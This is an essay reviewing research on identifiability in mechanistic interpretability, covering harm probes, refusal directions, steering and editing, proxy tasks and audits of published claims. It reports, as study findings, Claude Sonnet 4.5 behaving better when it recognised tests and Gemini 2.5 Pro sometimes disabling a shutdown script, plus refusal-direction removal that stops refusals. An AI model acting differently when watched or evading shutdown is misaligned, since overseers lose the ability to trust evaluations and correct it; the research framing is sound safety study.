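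*What's your Use Case?* had already proposed sorting interpretability claims by Pearl's levels, with a different evaluation for each kind. The levels separate decoding from intervening, but they don't settle whether a mechanism is unique, or whether a finding carries over to new prompts or is true of anything outside the model.

### Decoding harmfulness

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of seven language models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

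To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the requests but keep the rest of the wording, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased the same harmless content, the probes classified 83% to 100% of it correctly. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

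The claim that the two sets of prompts can be told apart using the activations still holds, and it never needed identifiability. The mistake was labeling the probes' output "harmful". Harmful content and a certain style of phrasing occurred together in the training data, so "phrased like the harmful examples" described the output equally well.

The experiments don't show that the models fail to represent harm. The two other collections contain only harmful requests, so a badly placed cut-off could partly explain the low scores. Probes trained on data that separate harm from phrasing might also find a different direction that works better.

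A model can also contain information about harm without using it to decide whether to refuse. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harmful and harmless requests produce different activations in the middle layers, and the difference is much the same in every language. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal is almost perpendicular to that difference. This helps explain how the model can detect harm about equally well in several languages but refuse more reliably in some of them.

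*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore sets three conditions, taken from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that activations represent something. The activations must carry the information, the model must use it, and it must be possible to make the activations misrepresent it. If activations represent harm, removing that information should make the model worse at choosing what to refuse, and transplanting it into the activations for a harmless request should make the model more likely to treat that request as harmful. A probe tests only the first condition, that the activations carry the information.

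### What steering and editing require

In their 2026 position paper, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state a target quantity, a set of interventions and an equivalence class for every causal claim about a network. If the claim is that a steering vector increases refusals, the target quantity might be the change in the refusal rate over a given set of prompts. The interventions would be adding the vector at one layer, at several strengths. The equivalence class would contain every explanation that predicts the same change, so even a very large class would not be a problem for this claim.

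Joshi and colleagues also propose that different tasks need different degrees of identification. Suppose a model has separate variables for violence (v) and fraud (f), but a method recovers only the mixtures s = v + f and d = v − f.

- **Classification.** A linear classifier can still detect violence, because v = (s + d)/2. Any invertible linear mixture of the variables would do.
- **Steering.** Raising s by 2 raises both v and f by 1, which is fine if the aim is to make the model treat a request as more harmful in general. The method only has to keep this block of variables separate from unrelated ones, such as politeness.
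- **Editing.** Changing fraud and leaving violence alone is like editing a single stored fact. Neither s nor d does this, so the method has to recover the variables individually.

This ordering fits the common experience that steering works where editing single facts fails. But the requirement for editing may be stronger than necessary. Raising s by 1 and lowering d by 1 changes only f. A researcher could find this combination from examples in which fraud varies and violence doesn't, without identifying every other variable in the model. Joshi and colleagues leave open which equivalence classes are enough in practice.

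### When a way to control refusal is not yet its mechanism

Arditi et al. (2024) showed that removing one direction from a language model's activations can stop it from refusing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) points out that this leaves open what information the model uses to decide whether to refuse. The model might draw on everything it has learned about right and wrong, or only on a narrow signal of harm. Removing the direction would stop refusals in either case.

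To separate them, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests and swapped larger and larger parts of the activations that encode moral content. In OLMo-3, an open model, larger swaps had larger effects on moral judgements. The effect on refusals stopped growing at about the level that the harm signal alone produced, as the narrow explanation predicts.

This identifies one feature of the mechanism and leaves most of it unknown. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about three quarters of what drives refusal in OLMo-3 is outside the moral content that the swaps covered. The main causal test also used only 42 pairs of requests and one model. Less thorough checks suggested that refusal in a Llama model does depend on broad moral content, so the mechanism of refusal may differ between models.

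Choosing between rival explanations matters most when they would lead to different actions. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) studies how models respond to encoded requests. If an encoding makes a model stop refusing, the model may no longer recognise the request as harmful, in which case more or better safety training data could help. Or it may recognise the harm but fail to act on it, in which case the connection between recognition and refusal needs repair. Refusal rates are the same either way. The researchers tried to settle the question with a probe, decided that their evidence was only correlational, and reported the model's behaviour instead.

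### Judging by success on proxy tasks

Some researchers think interpretability research should focus less on finding the true explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks. They now choose a goal that matters for safety, find a measurable proxy task that tracks it, and try the simplest methods first.

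Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need a complete account of the network to learn that the original result was unreliable.

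Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and for a long time measured progress by how accurately and sparsely an autoencoder reconstructed activations. They write that they learned little from this about whether the features were useful. They learned more from proxy tasks. For instance, they had predicted that probes built on these features would generalise better to new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. They still consider the autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

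Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. The task must therefore rule out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal, which is an identifiability requirement. In the Sonnet example, subtracting the vector might only have reduced the model's awareness of being tested, or it might also have directly made the model behave worse, in which case the 8% would be partly a product of the edit. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size would help distinguish these two cases.

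Nanda and colleagues anticipate much of this. They warn that a lie detector could pass a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and they advise researchers to keep testing on different distributions. A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

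The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a good proxy task often separates rival explanations. Nanda and colleagues describe how Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a series of maths problems to solve, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model might have been resisting shutdown, or confused about which instruction took priority. After reading its reasoning, the researchers changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, and the model always complied. This is strong evidence against a determined effort to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't rule out a weaker tendency that yields to explicit orders. How far the result generalises therefore still depends on which explanations the test failed to exclude.

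Requiring a unique explanation would be too strict, however. In the XOR network described earlier, "not P" and "Q and not P" are different explanations that give the same output for every state an input can produce, so either can be used to predict the network's answers to ordinary inputs. Uniqueness also isn't sufficient, because the only explanation that fits a model's refusals in English could still fail in Hindi if the model uses other components there. The prediction itself has to be identifiable, and testing on prompts that differ in relevant ways is usually the most direct way to check it.

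### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, make the more modest demand that interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They compare the field with econometrics, where disputes about identification never ended but authors are expected to state such assumptions. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". A large effect from swapping activations shows that something changed, but concluding that the swapped components are the mechanism requires further assumptions.

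They want every paper to make clear whether it is making a causal claim and, if so, on what basis. The paper should then list its assumptions, explain what would count against each one, and discuss how the conclusions would change if it were false. For the claim that a certain circuit produces refusal, the list might be:

- The circuit includes every route by which the model comes to refuse.
- Swapping activations doesn't switch on a route that is normally inactive.
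- The measurement captures refusal. If it looks only for phrases such as "I can't help", it will miss refusals in other words.

Lin and Liu consider the objection that such lists would become boilerplate, and answer that reviewers should insist on substantive assumptions and tests. The risk is real, since stating an assumption doesn't make it true. Still, readers can use a list like the one above to decide which experiments to run next, and writing one takes far less work than proving that an explanation is unique.

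### Two audits of published papers

Both position papers try to measure how often researchers claim too much. For each of 186 claims in 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the causal level that the method can support with the level that the wording suggests. In 53.5% of the claims, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method supported. In a typical case, researchers swap activations and then state that they have found "the circuit".

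"About half" is a fair summary only with several qualifications:

- A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding. People set up checks of 43 of the claims against the original papers, and 84% of these needed no correction.
- The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as strong claims. It was 41.9% when the same model repeated the coding automatically with a fixed prompt.
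- Seven language models agreed only moderately about how strong the wording was (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). This was below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance.
- Hedges didn't lower the level of a claim, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

The paper classifies some words inconsistently. Its coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. The rules also treat "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim, although the paper explains elsewhere that finding one circuit and finding the only circuit are at the same causal level. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous than that half its claims are exaggerated. Joshi and colleagues themselves warn against using the figure to argue that interpretability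 findings are untrustworthy.

Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. Five used a validation measure to support a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person did all the coding, so these figures aren't estimates for the whole field.

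They then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no dedicated section. But the coders saw only the title, abstract and publication details, which can't show whether the full text has such a section. The evidence about missing sections therefore comes from the ten papers, and a paper can state its assumptions without giving them their own section. The coders also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Depending on how one resolves their disagreements, 19 to 26 of the abstracts used a validation measure in place of an identification argument.

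### Choosing the variables

More disclosure cannot settle what "refusal" or "harmful" should mean. The theorems of causal inference assume that someone has already defined the variables. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made a similar point in 2016 about whether obesity causes death. The question has no definite answer until someone specifies how people's weight would change, because exercise, surgery and illness can all make a person thinner but affect survival differently.

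The definition can change the result of an experiment on refusals too. Suppose that a model receives 100 harmful requests, and a researcher then adds a steering vector:

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | 40 | 50 |
| Vague answer that gives no real help | 25 | 15 |
| Full answer | 35 | 35 |

The vector raises the refusal rate from 40% to 50% if only explicit refusals count, but leaves it at 65% if unhelpful answers count as well. Both effects are identifiable. Which one matters depends on whether the researcher cares about how the model responds or about what users can do with its answers.

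Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that explanations of networks depend on the interpreter's concepts and goals. A sparse autoencoder assumes in advance that features are sparse and, usually, linear, so the variables it finds don't come from the network alone. Guaranteeing a model's behaviour also requires a more precise explanation than roughly steering it does.

Researchers can still test their choice of variable, so it isn't arbitrary. An intervention can show that a variable is badly defined, for example if two activation values that supposedly mean the same thing lead to different outputs. People can read a sample of the responses and check whether a definition matches their judgement, and researchers can publish the definition and labels with the code. These checks can rule out a bad variable, but they can't show which of several good ones is worth studying.

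### From the model to the world

Even if a researcher overcame all these problems and knew exactly how the model decides what to refuse, the model's internals might not show what makes requests harmful. The model learned from text and from people's labels, which are only proxies for the consequences of answering.

McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, analyses this problem for any science that relies on proxies. Different mechanisms, measured in different ways, can produce the same data. If two such mechanisms imply different answers to a question about the world, a method that uses only the data is as likely to give a particular answer under one mechanism as under the other. Its error rates under the two mechanisms must then add up to at least 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them.

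McCormick illustrates the point with Gregor Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with one another, round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas appeared in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Inheritance explains this ratio. So does a rival account in which every pea is round with probability 3/4 and yellow with probability 3/4, whatever its parents were. A different cross separates the two accounts:

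| Offspring | Hybrid × hybrid, both accounts | Hybrid × wrinkled green, Mendel | Hybrid × wrinkled green, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round yellow | 9/16 | 1/4 | 9/16 |
| Round green | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| Wrinkled yellow | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| Wrinkled green | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

McCormick also trained small neural networks on simulated peas and tested them on predicting the offspring of the second cross. Networks trained only on the first cross made different predictions, even when they predicted the first cross about equally well. Among the best networks, the average distance from their mean prediction fell from 0.095 to 0.029 once the training data included other crosses and recorded which cross produced each pea. This comparison favors McCormick's argument, because the new data included the cross the networks had to predict. It still shows that labeled data from other crosses helps.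 Even another million peas from the first cross would not have distinguished the two accounts.

Proxies can also support a wrong theory for a long time. In the nineteenth century, many doctors believed that bad air caused epidemics. Foul smells did predict disease, and cleaning up cities improved health, because sewage produced both the smell and the infections. Doctors abandoned the theory because of new kinds of evidence, such as comparisons between households with different water supplies.

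Harmful requests raise the same problem as the disease classifier. Suppose the people who labelled the training data marked every question about picking locks as harmful. Perhaps many of those who ask go on to commit burglaries, or perhaps nearly all of them are locked out of their own homes and the labellers were being cautious. The trained model would be the same in either case, so tracing every step from the word "lock" to the refusal wouldn't show which case is true.

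In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Buijsman argues in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* that a structural causal model extracted from this predictor could describe the predictor correctly but still be wrong about the patients.

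Whether it is wrong to say that asthma lowers the risk of dying of pneumonia depends on the question being asked. Buijsman calls the extra care a confounder, but the care is a consequence of having asthma. Under the hospitals' existing policy, asthma may really have lowered a patient's risk. It would be a dangerous mistake to conclude that patients with asthma could safely do without intensive care. Claims about the world, like claims about networks, therefore need a stated target quantity and intervention.

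Philosophers disagree about whether scientists can learn about the world from a model they don't understand. Emily Sullivan argued in 2019 that they can, if there is enough independent evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart criticised this view in 2022, and Buijsman sides with them. He thinks explaining a predictive model can produce good candidate explanations of the world, which scientists then have to test. Both Sullivan's connecting evidence and Buijsman's tests have to come from outside the model, so the disagreement has limited bearing on identifiability. The main exception would be a model whose training already contained such evidence, like the agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem, which perform well after every intervention.

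McCormick grants that useful science often proceeds without full identification. Partial evidence can rule out some explanations or bound an effect, as long as researchers report what remains possible. Researchers may also prefer the simplest explanation, but McCormick counts that preference as an identifying assumption, which they should state like any other.

For the questions about locks, the model's internals could suggest a hypothesis, such as that requests mentioning someone else's property are the dangerous ones. Testing it would require data on what people do after the model answers such requests and after it refuses them. Even answering a burglar's request might make little difference if the same instructions are easy to find elsewhere.
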